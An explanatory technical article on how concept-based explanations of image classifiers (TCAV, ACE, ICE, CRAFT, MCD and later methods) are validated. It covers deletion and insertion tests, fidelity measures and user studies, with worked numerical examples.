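# How concept-based visual explanations are validated: fidelity tests and user studies

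## What a concept-based explanation is and what has to be checked

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as "zebra" or "police van". Most current classifiers are neural networks, whose millions of internal numbers come from training on labelled pictures rather than from rules a programmer wrote, so inspecting those numbers doesn't directly show why a picture received its label. A concept-based explanation tries to explain the decision through concepts, which are recurring visual patterns, such as "beak" or "striped fur", that an explanation method finds in, or assigns to, the network's internal activity. It gives each concept a number for how much that concept counts towards the output.

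A concept-based explanation rests on the claims that its concepts reflect what the network computes and that people will recognise the same pattern in the pictures that stand for a concept. Either claim can be false even when the explanation looks convincing, so researchers have developed tests for both.

### From an image to a prediction

An image enters the network as three numbers for every pixel, one each for red, green and blue, and a series of layers transforms these numbers. In a convolutional neural network (CNN), the type studied in most early work on concepts, each layer runs the same set of pattern detectors at every position of the image. The result is a feature map, which *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018) pictures as a cube of numbers. Two of its dimensions give the position in the image, and the third gives the detector, or channel.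 A feature map of height h and width w with c channels holds h × w activation vectors, each c numbers long, and each vector describes one region of the image. In ResNet50, a standard CNN, the last feature map for an image of the usual size has 7 × 7 positions and 2,048 channels. Early layers respond mostly to edges, and later ones to more complex shapes and parts of objects.

ResNet50 then averages the activation vectors over all positions (global average pooling) and multiplies the average by a table of learned weights. This yields one number per class, the logit, which can be large, small or negative. A last step, the softmax, turns the logits z into probabilities that add up to one:

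p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Adding 10 to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so an explanation of the logits has more to account for than an explanation of the probabilities. *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (Zhang, Madumal and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the method ICE, removes the softmax and works with the logits.

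Concept methods also split the network in two at a chosen layer. If F is the whole network and I an image, then F(I) = C(E(I)), where the feature extractor E produces the feature map and the classifier C turns that map into logits. The split only determines which layer is examined and doesn't change the computation. A late layer holds patterns closer to whole object parts and leaves less computation in C to account for. After the last feature map of ResNet50, for example, C is only an average and a weighted sum. Zhang and colleagues split the network there for that reason.

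### Where the evidence lies and what it is

The older way to explain a prediction is a heatmap, also called a saliency map or attribution map. The simplest kind colours each pixel by how much the logit for a class such as "zebra" would change if that pixel changed slightly. The map shows which regions mattered, but not whether the network responded to a shape, a texture, a colour or something without a name in those regions. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) adds that a heatmap concerns a single picture. If the ears are brighter in one cat's heatmap than in another's, a user still cannot tell how much ears count for the class "cat".

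*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) opens with a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon that ResNet50 labels "shovel". A heatmap marks parts of the photograph, but the viewer still has to guess why they led to that label. The concept-based explanation marks two patterns in separate places. One looks like dirt, which is common in pictures of shovels, and the other looks like ski trousers, which people wear to clear snow from a drive. If the explanation is correct, it makes the mistake understandable.

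### Concept vectors

Kim and colleagues represented a concept as a vector in a network's activation space, and most later methods do the same. In their method, TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), the user chooses a concept, such as "striped", and collects photographs of striped things and a second set of random photographs. The user runs both sets through the network up to a chosen layer and trains a linear classifier to separate the two groups of activations. The concept vector v is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the striped examples.

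We can use this direction, v, to measure how much the concept matters to a class. Let a be the activations of one zebra picture and h(a) the zebra logit computed from them. The logit's sensitivity to the concept is the directional derivative ∇h(a) · v, the rate at which the logit rises as the activations move in the "striped" direction. The TCAV score, one measure of what the literature calls concept importance, is the share of zebra pictures for which this derivative is positive.

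Even a set of pictures with nothing in common yields a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with new random photographs, and accept a concept only if its scores differ consistently from 0.5. This guards against meaningless vectors but not against a poor choice of concepts. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) argue in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* that the number of possible concepts is unlimited, and that people may never think to test the one that drives the prediction. In their method, ACE, and its successors, an algorithm finds the candidate concepts instead.

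### Finding concepts without labels

The algorithms look quite different from one another, but Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, show that they solve variants of a single problem, which mathematicians call dictionary learning. Take many images of one class and stack all their activation vectors as the rows of a large matrix V. Then look for a set of concept vectors P and a table of concept scores S such that

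V = SP + U

with the remainder U as small as possible. The product SP is the reconstructed feature map. As a toy case, suppose that a layer had only three channels and that the activation vector at one position were (4, 2, 6). From the concept vectors (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), scores of 4 and 2 rebuild it exactly. Real activations leave a remainder, and the methods differ in what they permit S and P to contain.

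ACE applies k-means clustering to the activations of image segments. K-means sorts the activation vectors into groups and takes the centre of each group as a concept vector. It assigns each vector to only one concept and rebuilds it as the nearest centre, so (4, 2, 6) would become (5, 1, 6) if that were the nearest centre. The rebuilt values stay close to activations that really occur, but a region that contains both an eye and fur has to be assigned to a single concept.

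Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions, at right angles to one another, along which the activations vary most. For a given number of directions, it reconstructs the activations with the smallest squared error, so it compresses them well. However, the scores can be negative, and a negative amount of a concept such as "beak" is hard to interpret. PCA can also miss a pattern that hardly varies, such as the dog's head that appears in every picture of a dog.

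Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) allows no negative numbers in S or P. Concepts can then add up but never cancel, which favours a description in parts, such as some eye, some fur and some ear. NMF suits networks whose activations are never negative, such as those produced by the common ReLU operation, which sets negative values to zero. ICE and CRAFT both rely on NMF. Olah and colleagues had already used it to group activations, and wrote that in their experience the groups seemed more meaningful, though less efficient as a representation.

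The fourth method, the sparse autoencoder, is a small network trained to reconstruct activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned set. Its encoder turns each activation vector into a long list of scores, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds the vector from the nonzero scores. The set usually holds more directions than the layer has channels. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) summarises the theory behind this choice, which is that networks may represent more features than they have neurons. Researchers developed the technique mainly on language models and then applied it to vision. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) reports that they use it there to recover object parts, textures and attributes.

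None of these algorithms can be assumed to find the definitive set of concepts in a network. K-means and NMF produce different lists from the same feature maps. In *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, Squires and Ravikumar (2026) stress that even a single method, the sparse autoencoder, can arrive at very different concepts from the same data when only the random starting point changes. A small remainder U is therefore weak evidence that a particular set of concepts is the right one.

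### What a person gets to see

A concept vector in ResNet50's last feature map is a list of 2,048 numbers, which no user can interpret. The user instead sees prototype images, the images in which the concept scores highest. ICE ranks images by the concept's average score over all positions. It then overlays the scores on the image as a map, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and highlights the areas above 0.5. CRAFT shows small crops instead of whole images.

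The importance scores appear next to the prototypes. For the class "chain saw", Fel and colleagues display six concepts, which they describe as the saw's engine, its blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk, with a bar for the influence of each. This is a global explanation because it covers the whole class. A local explanation shows where each concept occurs in a single picture and, in ICE, how concept scores multiplied by concept weights add up to an approximation of the class score.

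The algorithm returns vectors, scores and pictures. The words "engine" and "jeans" come from the researchers who looked at the crops, and Fel and colleagues are careful to write that the concepts "seem to be" these things. Another viewer might see legs in the jeans crops, or the colour blue.

### Three questions

*Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2025) distinguishes faithfulness from interpretability. An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the network actually computes, and interpretable if people can understand it. Researchers cannot observe faithfulness directly, so they measure fidelity, the agreement between the network's outputs and the outputs obtained from the explanation. Some disagreement is inevitable because every explanation leaves something out. Measuring fidelity requires a surrogate, a function that turns the explanation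 back into a prediction. ICE, for instance, feeds the reconstructed feature map to the rest of the network. Researchers also use deletion tests, in which they remove the most important concepts first and record how fast performance falls.

A test on people has to establish whether they see one consistent pattern in a concept's examples. Ghorbani and colleagues require that the examples of a concept resemble one another and differ from those of other concepts, and that different people attach similar meanings to them. A concept can meet the first requirement and fail the second, since one viewer may find a set of pictures coherent but call it something that nobody else would. Experimenters therefore ask participants to pick out the pictures that belong together, or to name what they see, and compare the answers with the chance level, the score that someone without any information about the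 concept would reach.

The last thing to check is whether the explanation helps people predict the network's outputs. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) treats the user as a "meta-predictor", someone who learns to make these predictions. Participants first study images together with the network's outputs and the explanations. They then see new images without explanations and predict the network's output for each. A control group does the same training without explanations, and the difference in accuracy between the groups measures how much the explanations helped. The test leaves out the explanations because one that gave away the answer would let participants score perfectly without learning anything about the network. Predictions are compared with the network's output, not the image's correct label, because participants have to predict the network's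 mistakes too.

An explanation can pass one of these checks and still fail the next. Colin and colleagues point out that a complete list of a network's parameters would be entirely faithful but useless to anyone, while a simplification may be easy to understand but wrong. With concepts, the second problem is harder to notice. The prototype images for a concept may show only wheels, even if the network's output barely depends on the corresponding direction in its activations.

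### Why good examples are not enough

Papers on interpretability have often relied on a few striking pictures as evidence. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argue that this practice makes two assumptions that researchers too seldom check: that the method represents something real about the network, and that the chosen examples represent the phenomenon. A good picture makes readers feel they understand the network whether or not either assumption holds. Many heatmaps, for example, emphasise edges, which also catch the human eye, so such a map will look sensible even if it carries no information about the network. Selecting examples adds to the problem, because someone who inspects hundreds of concepts and prints the four best has shown only that four good ones exist.

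Prototype images show only the extreme of a concept's range. Leavitt and Morcos cite an example from the researcher Ferenc Huszár, in which a neuron that responds to images of random noise may have a plain grey square as its computed "optimal" input, though the images that actually activate it look like static. Prototypes avoid this particular problem because they are real photographs, but the five with the highest scores may all show a beak while the next five hundred images show anything pointed and yellow.

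Leavitt and Morcos propose stating falsifiable hypotheses, preferably about causes, for example that changing a particular part of the representation should change a particular output. They also call for quantitative measurements instead of inspection, a baseline for comparison, and controlled experiments with human subjects. Zhang and colleagues cite this demand as a reason for running a user study on ICE. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) repeats the demand and finds that methods that intervene on the network come closer to meeting it, but often still lack a stable unit to intervene on and a clear criterion of failure.

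For the astronaut with the shovel, such a criterion could include three results that would count against the explanation. The "shovel" logit might not change when someone removes the ski-trouser concept from the activations. Viewers might disagree about whether the crops show trousers, snow or creased fabric. People who had studied many such explanations might be unable to predict which other photographs the network would classify as shovels. The picture of the astronaut, however apt, does not rule out any of these results.

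## ACE (2019): deleting image segments and spotting the odd one out

Ghorbani and colleagues tested the concepts from ACE (Automatic Concept-based Explanations) on the network and on people. They erased or restored the image segments belonging to a concept and recorded how often the network predicted the right class. They also asked participants to spot the segment that didn't belong with the others and to name what a group of segments showed.

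### How ACE builds its concepts

Ghorbani and colleagues tested ACE on Inception-V3, a CNN trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They picked 100 classes at random and took 50 training images from each. They then used SLIC, a fast segmentation algorithm, to divide each image three separate times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments. They used three sizes so that the largest segments could contain whole objects, the medium ones parts of objects, and the smallest ones textures or colours.

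Inception-V3 accepts only one image size, so ACE resizes each segment, ignoring its proportions, and pads the rest of the frame with the grey that the network receives as zero. It then passes the result through the network and records the activations at a late layer called "mixed_8". Earlier research found that images with nearby activations in the late layers of such networks tend to look alike to people, so ACE uses the distance between activations as a measure of visual similarity.

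ACE then uses k-means to group the segments of a class into 25 clusters and keeps the 40 segments nearest to each cluster's centre, so at most 1,000 of the roughly 7,250 segments from 50 images remain. It also drops clusters with very few members and clusters whose segments come from only one or a few images, such as a cluster of grass segments from a single photograph of a police van. ACE treats each remaining cluster as a concept and ranks the concepts by TCAV score.

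Some rankings were unexpected. For the class "basketball", the players' jerseys ranked above the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues found jerseys in 48 of the 50 training images they checked for this class, which makes it plausible that the network had learned to use jerseys as a cue. This isn't proof, because the TCAV score only describes how the logit responds to a slight shift in the activations.

### Adding and removing concepts

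Ghorbani and colleagues adapted two measures from research on heatmaps to test the effect of adding a concept or removing it entirely. One is the smallest set of concepts that is enough for a correct prediction, and the other is the smallest set whose removal makes it wrong. Later papers call the two tests concept insertion and concept deletion.

The insertion and deletion tests both used 1,000 validation images from the same 100 classes. The researchers segmented each image as before and assigned every segment to the concept with the most similar examples. For insertion, they started from a blank image and added segments one concept at a time, most important first. For deletion, they started from the full image and removed concepts in the same order. They measured the network's accuracy after each step.

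The five most important concepts were enough to bring accuracy to roughly 80% of its original level. Removing those five made the network misclassify more than 80% of the images it had classified correctly. Ghorbani and colleagues also plotted the curves for concepts in random order and in reverse order of importance. A deletion test needs these baselines because accuracy eventually falls no matter what is erased, so only the difference between the orders is evidence for the ranking.

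However, the baselines don't account for concept size. The curves are plotted by number of concepts rather than number of pixels, and removing a concept that covers half the picture will do more damage than removing one that covers a twentieth, even if the network relies equally on both.

A further experiment tested whether the concepts need to be in their usual places. For each class, the researchers made 100 images by pasting examples of the four most important concepts at random positions on a blank background. The network classified more than 80% of these collages correctly in 20 classes, and more than 40% in over half of the classes. Guessing among 1,000 classes would succeed 0.1% of the time. (The paper prints 0.001%, apparently the fraction with a percent sign attached.) The network recognized zebra skin, the pattern of a king snake and basketball jerseys without the rest of the scene.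 The result is strongest for textures like these. When a concept consists of coarse segments, one pasted piece may contain nearly the whole object, so a correct prediction is unsurprising.

### The intruder and the one-word description

The first human test adapted a method from research on topic models, which are programs that sort words into themes. In each question, participants saw six images and picked the one that was conceptually different. Fifteen questions used concepts from ACE, and fifteen used hand-labelled concepts from an existing dataset. Four practice questions didn't count. On average, the 30 participants correctly answered 14.9 of the 15 ACE questions (99%) and 14.6 of the 15 hand-labelled ones (97%). Random guessing would get one in six right.

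ACE's clusters look coherent, at least to these participants, but both scores were so close to the maximum that the test could hardly have distinguished good concepts from excellent ones. Its difficulty also depends on the intruder, and Ghorbani and colleagues don't explain how they chose theirs. For one class, ACE returned wavy, calm and shiny water as three separate concepts. A segment of calm water would be much harder to spot among five segments of wavy water than a car wheel would. ACE also makes the task easier by discarding the segments far from each cluster's centre before the test.

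In the second test, 30 participants chose the more meaningful of two sets of four segments. One set came from a single concept and the other was drawn at random from images of the same class. Participants chose the concept 95.6% of the time (chance is 50%), then described their choice in one word. For one set, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". Averaged over all questions, 56% of participants used the most frequent word or a synonym (55% in a figure caption), and the two most frequent words accounted for 77% of the descriptions.

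The naming result is harder to interpret than the other two because it has no baseline. Nobody named the random segments or the hand-labelled concepts, so we don't know whether 56% is high. Someone also had to decide which words count as synonyms, and the total changes considerably depending on whether "face" is close enough to "person". One NeurIPS 2019 reviewer of Ghorbani and colleagues' paper suggested a similarity score for the descriptions, which later user studies adopted. Another found the description of the human experiments very hard to follow.

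Neither test involves the network's predictions, so the insertion and deletion tests have to carry the claim of faithfulness alone.

### What a grey patch does to an image

Deleting a concept by painting over pixels assumes that this removes the concept and changes nothing else. Kumar and Ahuja dispute this on two grounds. First, it is unclear what counts as deleting a concept, since the replacement has to remove every trace of it and leave all other concepts untouched. Second, the altered image may lie "off the data manifold", meaning that it is unlike any naturally occurring image. A network's output on such an image may have little to do with how it handles ordinary photographs.

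The first problem is that the shape of a mask can leak information about the class, as Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022) showed in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*. If someone cuts a bird out of a photograph along its outline and fills the hole with grey, the hole is still shaped like a bird. Accuracy then falls less than it should, and an important concept appears unimportant.

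Unnatural images produce the opposite error. According to *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022), masking even a small area anywhere in an image can make a CNN output the wrong class. The network appears to respond to the pattern of the mask instead of the parts that remain visible. For example, blanking out small squares at random makes ResNets more likely to label the image a maze or a crossword.

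Comparing deletion orders may not cancel this effect, even though every order involves grey patches. Balasubramanian and Feizi removed small square patches from ImageNet pictures and found that ResNet-50 lost accuracy faster when they removed patches at random than when they started with the most salient ones. Their explanation is that salient regions tend to be contiguous, while random removal leaves scattered black squares that look like a crossword. The size of the artefact thus depends on the layout of the holes, so a concept spread over many small segments could rank as important in a deletion test merely because removing it leaves a stranger image.

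Vielhaben, Blüecher and Strodthoff (2023), in *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*, object that ACE relies on artificial images even before the test, because it computes its clusters from stretched and padded segments with distorted proportions and no information about scale. The activations that define a concept may therefore partly reflect the padding.

### Inpainting, and masking inside the network

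Vielhaben and colleagues kept the deletion test but replaced the grey patches with inpainting, which fills a hole with a plausible continuation of its surroundings. They used a classical algorithm rather than a generative model. They left out insertion because it starts from an almost empty picture, which would need far better inpainting to look realistic. They also plotted accuracy against the share of pixels removed, which deals with the problem of concept size.

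Their own method, MCD, represents a concept by several directions in activation space instead of one. They compared it with ACE, simpler variants of MCD and a PCA-based version of ICE, using a ResNet50 and ten ImageNet classes. With the PCA-based version, accuracy stopped falling after the first concept, which suggests it had found only one relevant concept per class. Among the methods whose accuracy kept falling, MCD's fell most steeply. The comparison provides little evidence about the usual version of ICE, which is based on NMF.

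Vielhaben and colleagues also point out that a steep deletion curve can be a bad sign. A method that assigned the entire object to a single concept would produce the sharpest possible drop, but its explanation would amount to "the police van is important for the class police van". A good deletion score therefore counts in a method's favour only if the method divides the object into several concepts.

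Inpainting has a weakness of its own. If the hole was a dog's snout, Balasubramanian and Feizi note, a generative model may well paint the snout back in. They proposed to leave the hole empty and to change how the network processes it, a technique they call layer masking. Each layer g receives the activations x together with a mask m that marks the visible positions with 1 and the hidden ones with 0:

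g_m(x, m) = (g(Pad(x, m)), MaxPool(m))

Pad sets the hidden positions to zero, then fills a narrow strip along the edge with averages of the visible neighbours. Without the strip, the sudden step from image to zero would activate the network's edge detectors. MaxPool updates the mask so that a position in the next layer counts as visible if any position feeding into it was visible. Finally, the network averages only the visible positions. With up to half of each picture removed in small squares, ResNet-50 still classified over 70% of ImageNet images correctly.

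*Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* (Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues, 2025) built this technique into HU-MCD, a successor to MCD. HU-MCD takes its segments from the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a network that outlines objects and their parts much more precisely than SLIC. Around a tightly outlined car tyre, however, the averaged strip would blur away the edge that makes it look like a tyre. HU-MCD therefore applies the mask only after the first layer, which gives the network a narrow band of real context around each segment. This lets through some of the image that the mask is meant to hide, and Grobrügge and colleagues concede that the solution is pragmatic but imperfect.

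Grobrügge and colleagues ran deletion and insertion on 500 images from the ten classes that Vielhaben and colleagues had used. HU-MCD did better than ACE and MCD on both tests overall, though in places its lead over MCD was very small. On insertion, ACE was close to random. This is hard to reconcile with the 2019 result, in which five ACE concepts restored most of the accuracy. The network, the classes and the details of the test had all changed, and the scores evidently depend heavily on them. Grobrügge and colleagues kept the original implementations of ACE and MCD. Kumar and Ahuja list grey fill for ACE, inpainting for MCD and masking for HU-MCD, so if each method also kept its own way of deleting, the curves reflect differences in deletion as well as in the concepts.

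Kumar and Ahuja conclude that deletion tests are unreliable and won't use them even for comparison. They also reject deleting concept scores instead of pixels, as CRAFT does, because altered activations can be just as unnatural as altered images. Their conclusion seems right for any single score, but comparing methods with the same masks and the same way of erasing still gives some information about which ranking is better.

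### The same test in 2026

Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026), in *ConEx*, followed ACE's protocol with 100 random ImageNet classes and 1,000 images. Their method, ConEx, obtains a list of visual attributes for each class from a language model, locates them in the images with a segmentation model, and computes a concept vector from the segments. They summarise each curve by the area under it. A low area is good for deletion, since it means that accuracy collapses early, and a high area is good for insertion. For ResNet-50 they report these scores:

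| Test | ACE | ICE | MCD | ConEx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion (lower is better) | 10.82 | 11.28 | 9.56 | 8.74 |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 44.89 | 43.74 | 48.16 | 51.20 |

ACE was nearly random on insertion a year earlier, but here it is only about six points behind the best method. Part of that gap could come from the ranking rather than the concepts themselves, because ACE ranks concepts by one TCAV score per class, while MCD computes their importance for each image. The results for two vision transformers, a newer type of network, help to separate these explanations. For those networks, Elisha and colleagues used TCAV scores for the ranking, and the four methods finished in the same order.

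The test may also favour ConEx because SAM supplied the masks and ConEx builds its concepts from segments of the same kind, whereas ICE and MCD locate theirs on the coarse grid of a feature map. The table has no random order for comparison and no margin of error. Elisha and colleagues repeated their perturbation tests with black, noise, blur and patches of other images as the filling. ConEx stayed ahead each time, and the differences between methods varied by less than 2%. If that means percentage points, the choice of filling could change the gap between methods by more than the 0.82 points that separate ConEx from MCD on deletion.

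## ICE (2021): replacing feature maps by their reconstruction

ACE's deletion test alters the image, so the network's output may change because of the alteration itself rather than the missing concept. The test introduced with ICE instead runs the network on the unaltered image, replaces the resulting feature map with one rebuilt from the concepts, and passes it through the remaining layers to get a prediction. If the output hardly changes, the concepts have kept most of the information the classifier needed.

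*Improving Interpretability of CNN Models Using Non-Negative Concept Activation Vectors* (Zhang, Miller and colleagues, 2020) presented a first version of the method. Zhang and colleagues published the revised version, named ICE, in May 2021 in the proceedings of AAAI, a large artificial intelligence conference. Besides fidelity and interpretability, they wanted explanations to use few concepts, because people can hold only so much in short-term memory. Using fewer concepts usually loses more information and reduces fidelity, so their experiments vary the number of concepts.

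### Rebuilding the map

ICE stacks the activation vectors from the training images of one class into the matrix V. For 1,000 images and ResNet50's last layer, V would have 49,000 rows, one for each of the 49 positions per image, and 2,048 columns. NMF then looks for the scores S and the concept vectors P that

minimise ‖V − SP‖_F, with S ≥ 0 and P ≥ 0,

where ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The difference between V and SP is the residual U, so V = SP + U. The user decides how many concepts P contains.

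For a new image, ICE keeps P fixed and computes only the scores S that best reconstruct the image's activations. With ten concepts, this reduces the 100,352 numbers in the feature map to 490. Multiplying S by P gives a feature map of the original size, which replaces the original as input to the unchanged classifier C. The test compares the network's output, C(E(I)), with the surrogate's output, C(SP).

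"Invertible" in the method's name refers to this mapping from scores back to activations. It isn't a strict mathematical inverse, because SP doesn't contain U, which cannot be recovered from the scores.

The surrogate is also not trained to imitate the network, as many other surrogates are. A decision tree fitted to a network's predictions, for example, may reach the same answers in a different way. In ICE, any agreement has to come from the rebuilt activations, since the network's own layers process them from there.

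### Why the concept weights are exact after the last layer

For most layers, Zhang and colleagues have to estimate the concept weights that a local explanation uses. They approximate TCAV's directional derivative by shifting the activations A slightly along a concept vector v, once in each direction, and comparing the logits of class k:

weight ≈ [C_k(A + εv) − C_k(A − εv)] / 2ε

The result can vary from image to image because the later layers are nonlinear, so ICE averages it over the training images.

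This estimate isn't needed for the last feature map of ResNet50, where only average pooling and a linear layer follow. Let a be the activation vector at one position, s its row of concept scores and u its residual, so that a = sP + u. Averaging over all positions, marked with a bar, gives

ā = s̄P + ū

The linear layer multiplies this average by the class weights W and adds a constant b:

logit = āW + b = s̄(PW) + ūW + b

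The concept weights are the entries of PW. If one concept's average score rises by one with everything else fixed, the logit rises by exactly the corresponding entry in every image. Fel and colleagues later proved that, for this layer, several standard measures of a concept's importance, including switching it off and recording the drop, give the best possible order for deleting or inserting concepts. The choice of measure matters more in earlier layers.

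"Exact" describes only the arithmetic for a given P. Doubling a concept vector and halving its scores leaves SP unchanged but doubles the concept's weight, so a chart of weights alone can mislead unless all the vectors have the same length. Multiplying each score by its weight avoids this problem. The formula also contains a term, ūW, that belongs to no concept.

### Two formulas for agreement

Zhang and colleagues measure agreement in two ways, because a classifier can be read as a device that outputs a label or as one that outputs a score for each class. Let f be the network, f̂ the surrogate and X a set of images. Label fidelity is the share of images whose label stays the same:

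Fid_c = #{x in X : f(x) = f̂(x)} / #X

The formula follows a 1990s measure by Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik, who extracted decision trees from neural networks. Changes in the scores don't affect the result unless they alter the predicted label.

The second formula treats the output as a number, the logit of one class, and gives its relative error:

Fid_r = Σ |f(x) − f̂(x)| / Σ f(x)

Earlier work on surrogates used the squared error, but Zhang and colleagues preferred the relative error because it doesn't depend on the scale of the scores and is easier to interpret. A high Fid_c is good, but a high Fid_r is bad because it measures error.

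### A worked example

Suppose a layer has three channels and each feature map has a single position, so there is nothing to average. The concept vectors are (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0). The weights are (1, 0.5, 0) for class A and (0, 1, 0.8) for class B, and the constants b are zero.

The first image has the activation vector (3, 2, 1). The first concept puts equal amounts into the first and third channels, so its best fit to 3 and 1 is their mean, 2. The second concept reproduces the middle channel. Both scores are 2, and the rebuilt vector is (2, 2, 2). The second image has the activation vector (4, 1, 3), so its scores are 3.5 and 1, and the rebuilt vector is (3.5, 1, 3.5).

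| | Activations | Logit A | Logit B | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1, original | (3, 2, 1) | 4.0 | 2.8 | A |
| Image 1, rebuilt | (2, 2, 2) | 3.0 | 3.6 | B |
| Image 2, original | (4, 1, 3) | 4.5 | 3.4 | A |
| Image 2, rebuilt | (3.5, 1, 3.5) | 4.0 | 3.8 | A |

The first label flips from A to B and the second stays the same, so label fidelity is 1/2. The relative error for class A is (1 + 0.5) / (4 + 4.5) = 1.5/8.5, or about 18%.

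The concept weights PW give the same logits. The weights for class A are 1 and 0.5, so the first image gets a logit of 2 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 3. The weights for class B are 0.8 and 1, which gives 2 × 0.8 + 2 × 1 = 3.6. The first image's residual, (1, 0, −1), had added 1 to the logit of A and subtracted 0.8 from the logit of B, so B has the higher logit once the residual is removed.

Label fidelity doesn't reflect the drop in A's lead over B from 1.1 to 0.2 in the second image. The relative error for A leaves out the rise in B, which helped flip the first image's label.

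Relative error is independent of the scale of the logits, as Zhang and colleagues wanted, but it changes when a constant is added to all of them. Adding 10 to every logit would not change the prediction, but it would reduce the relative error in the example from 18% to about 5% (1.5/28.5).

A surrogate that ignored the images and always returned 4.25 for class A, the average of 4 and 4.5, would have a relative error of 0.5/8.5, or about 6%. If it also always answered "A", its label fidelity would be perfect. It would score better than the two concepts on both measures without explaining anything. A fidelity score therefore needs a baseline, just as a deletion curve does.

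### The experiment on ImageNet and CUB

Zhang and colleagues ran the test on ResNet50 with photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, and CUB, which has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. CUB requires finer distinctions, since two species may differ only in the colour of an eye or a wing. The researchers compared NMF with PCA and k-means clustering, varying the number of concepts from 5 to 50 in steps of five. They fitted each method on training images and measured fidelity on held-out images. The ImageNet tests took around 1,000 hours of computing.

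ICE factorised each class separately, so the concepts for "zebra" came only from zebra pictures. For label fidelity, Zhang and colleagues counted only the top five classes as candidates. For the relative error, they used only the logit of the image's true class and averaged the results over all classes.

PCA had the best fidelity on both measures. NMF came close, though it fell further behind as the number of concepts grew, and clustering was clearly the worst. With 30 or more concepts, NMF and PCA lowered the network's accuracy by only 2–5%.

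This order of the methods is mathematically expected, since PCA compresses activations best. PCA also subtracts the average activation vector at the start and adds it back at the end, which gives it one more vector than the number of concepts suggests. NMF has no such extra vector and cannot use negative numbers. Zhang and colleagues add that when the number of concepts rises, PCA keeps its existing directions and appends the next best one, while NMF has to readjust all of its directions.

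With ten clusters, k-means represents each position in the image by one of ten vectors, whereas NMF and PCA can mix their ten vectors in varying proportions. The comparison tests only part of ACE, because it clusters positions in the feature map instead of image segments. ACE's clusters were never meant to rebuild activations, so the poor score mostly confirms that k-means is a weak form of compression.

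Two features of the design make the absolute level of label fidelity hard to interpret. First, only five classes are candidates, so a random guess among them would be right 20% of the time instead of 0.1%, and a class outside the five can't be predicted even if its rebuilt logit would have been the highest. Second, each class has its own factorisation, whereas the worked example used one set of concepts for both classes. The logits of two competing classes therefore come from different reconstructions of the same image, and the predicted class depends partly on how well each class's concepts fit that image.

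The relative error has the baseline problem described above. It is computed from the logit for one class on images of that class, and these logits may well be similar across images. If so, a constant prediction would do fairly well. Clustering with a single cluster in effect gives this constant, because it replaces every activation vector with the class average, but the experiment starts at five clusters.

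### Accuracy and agreement with the network

The reported loss of 2–5% is a drop in accuracy, the share of images for which the surrogate predicts the true label. Fidelity measures the surrogate's agreement with the network, whether the network is right or wrong. The 2020 paper conflates the two in its caption for the label-fidelity curves, which gives "closer to the original model's accuracy" as the reason higher is better.

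The drop in accuracy can differ widely from the share of images on which the surrogate and the network disagree. Suppose a network classifies 76 of 100 images correctly, which is about ResNet50's rate on ImageNet, and its surrogate classifies 73 correctly. If the surrogate makes all of the network's mistakes and three more, the two agree on 97 images. But the surrogate could also be right on all 24 images that the network gets wrong, and wrong on 27 that the network gets right. They would then agree on only 49. Accuracy drops by three points in both cases, but only the first surrogate would be a good guide to the network.

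Mutahar and Miller (2022), in *Concept-based Explanations using Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors and Decision Tree*, reported the two measures separately. They rebuilt ICE as a baseline for TreeICE, their own method, which feeds the concept scores into a decision tree. They worked with small groups of bird species from CUB, between 4 and 14 at a time, and with 5 to 30 concepts. For each setting they took the average over ten groups of species. These are the means over all settings:

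| | Accuracy against true labels | Agreement with the network |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 97.75% | – |
| ICE (linear) | 88.50% | 88.93% |
| TreeICE (decision tree) | 78.67% | 78.71% |

The two numbers for ICE are almost equal, but they could not have differed by more than 2.25 points. When the network is right, agreeing with it is the same as finding the true label, and the network was wrong on only 2.25% of the images. On ImageNet, where ResNet50 is wrong on almost 24% of the images, the gap could be ten times as large.

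On average, ICE's accuracy was more than nine points below the network's, a much greater loss than the 2–5% that Zhang and colleagues report. At least part of this is because the average includes settings with very few concepts. With five concepts, ICE's scores fell steeply, in some settings to 20% or less, and the fall was sharper when more species were involved. Above 15 concepts, the scores changed little. There were also fewer concepts per species, because Mutahar and Miller chose one number of concepts for the whole group (for example, five for 14 species), while Zhang and colleagues gave each class its own set.

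Zhang and colleagues tested ICE with up to 50 concepts and found the small loss of accuracy at 30 or more, which is more than any user will study for a single class. In their user study, they computed ten concepts per class and showed participants the five with the highest weights. The best fidelity figures therefore come from explanations with more concepts than people see.

### Using the approximate model itself

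Zhang and colleagues suggest removing the gap between explanation and network by deploying the surrogate in place of the original if it is nearly as accurate. The surrogate's logit is s̄(PW) + b, with no residual term, so the sum of scores times weights is the actual calculation behind the prediction rather than an approximation. Deploying the surrogate means losing the 2–5% of accuracy.

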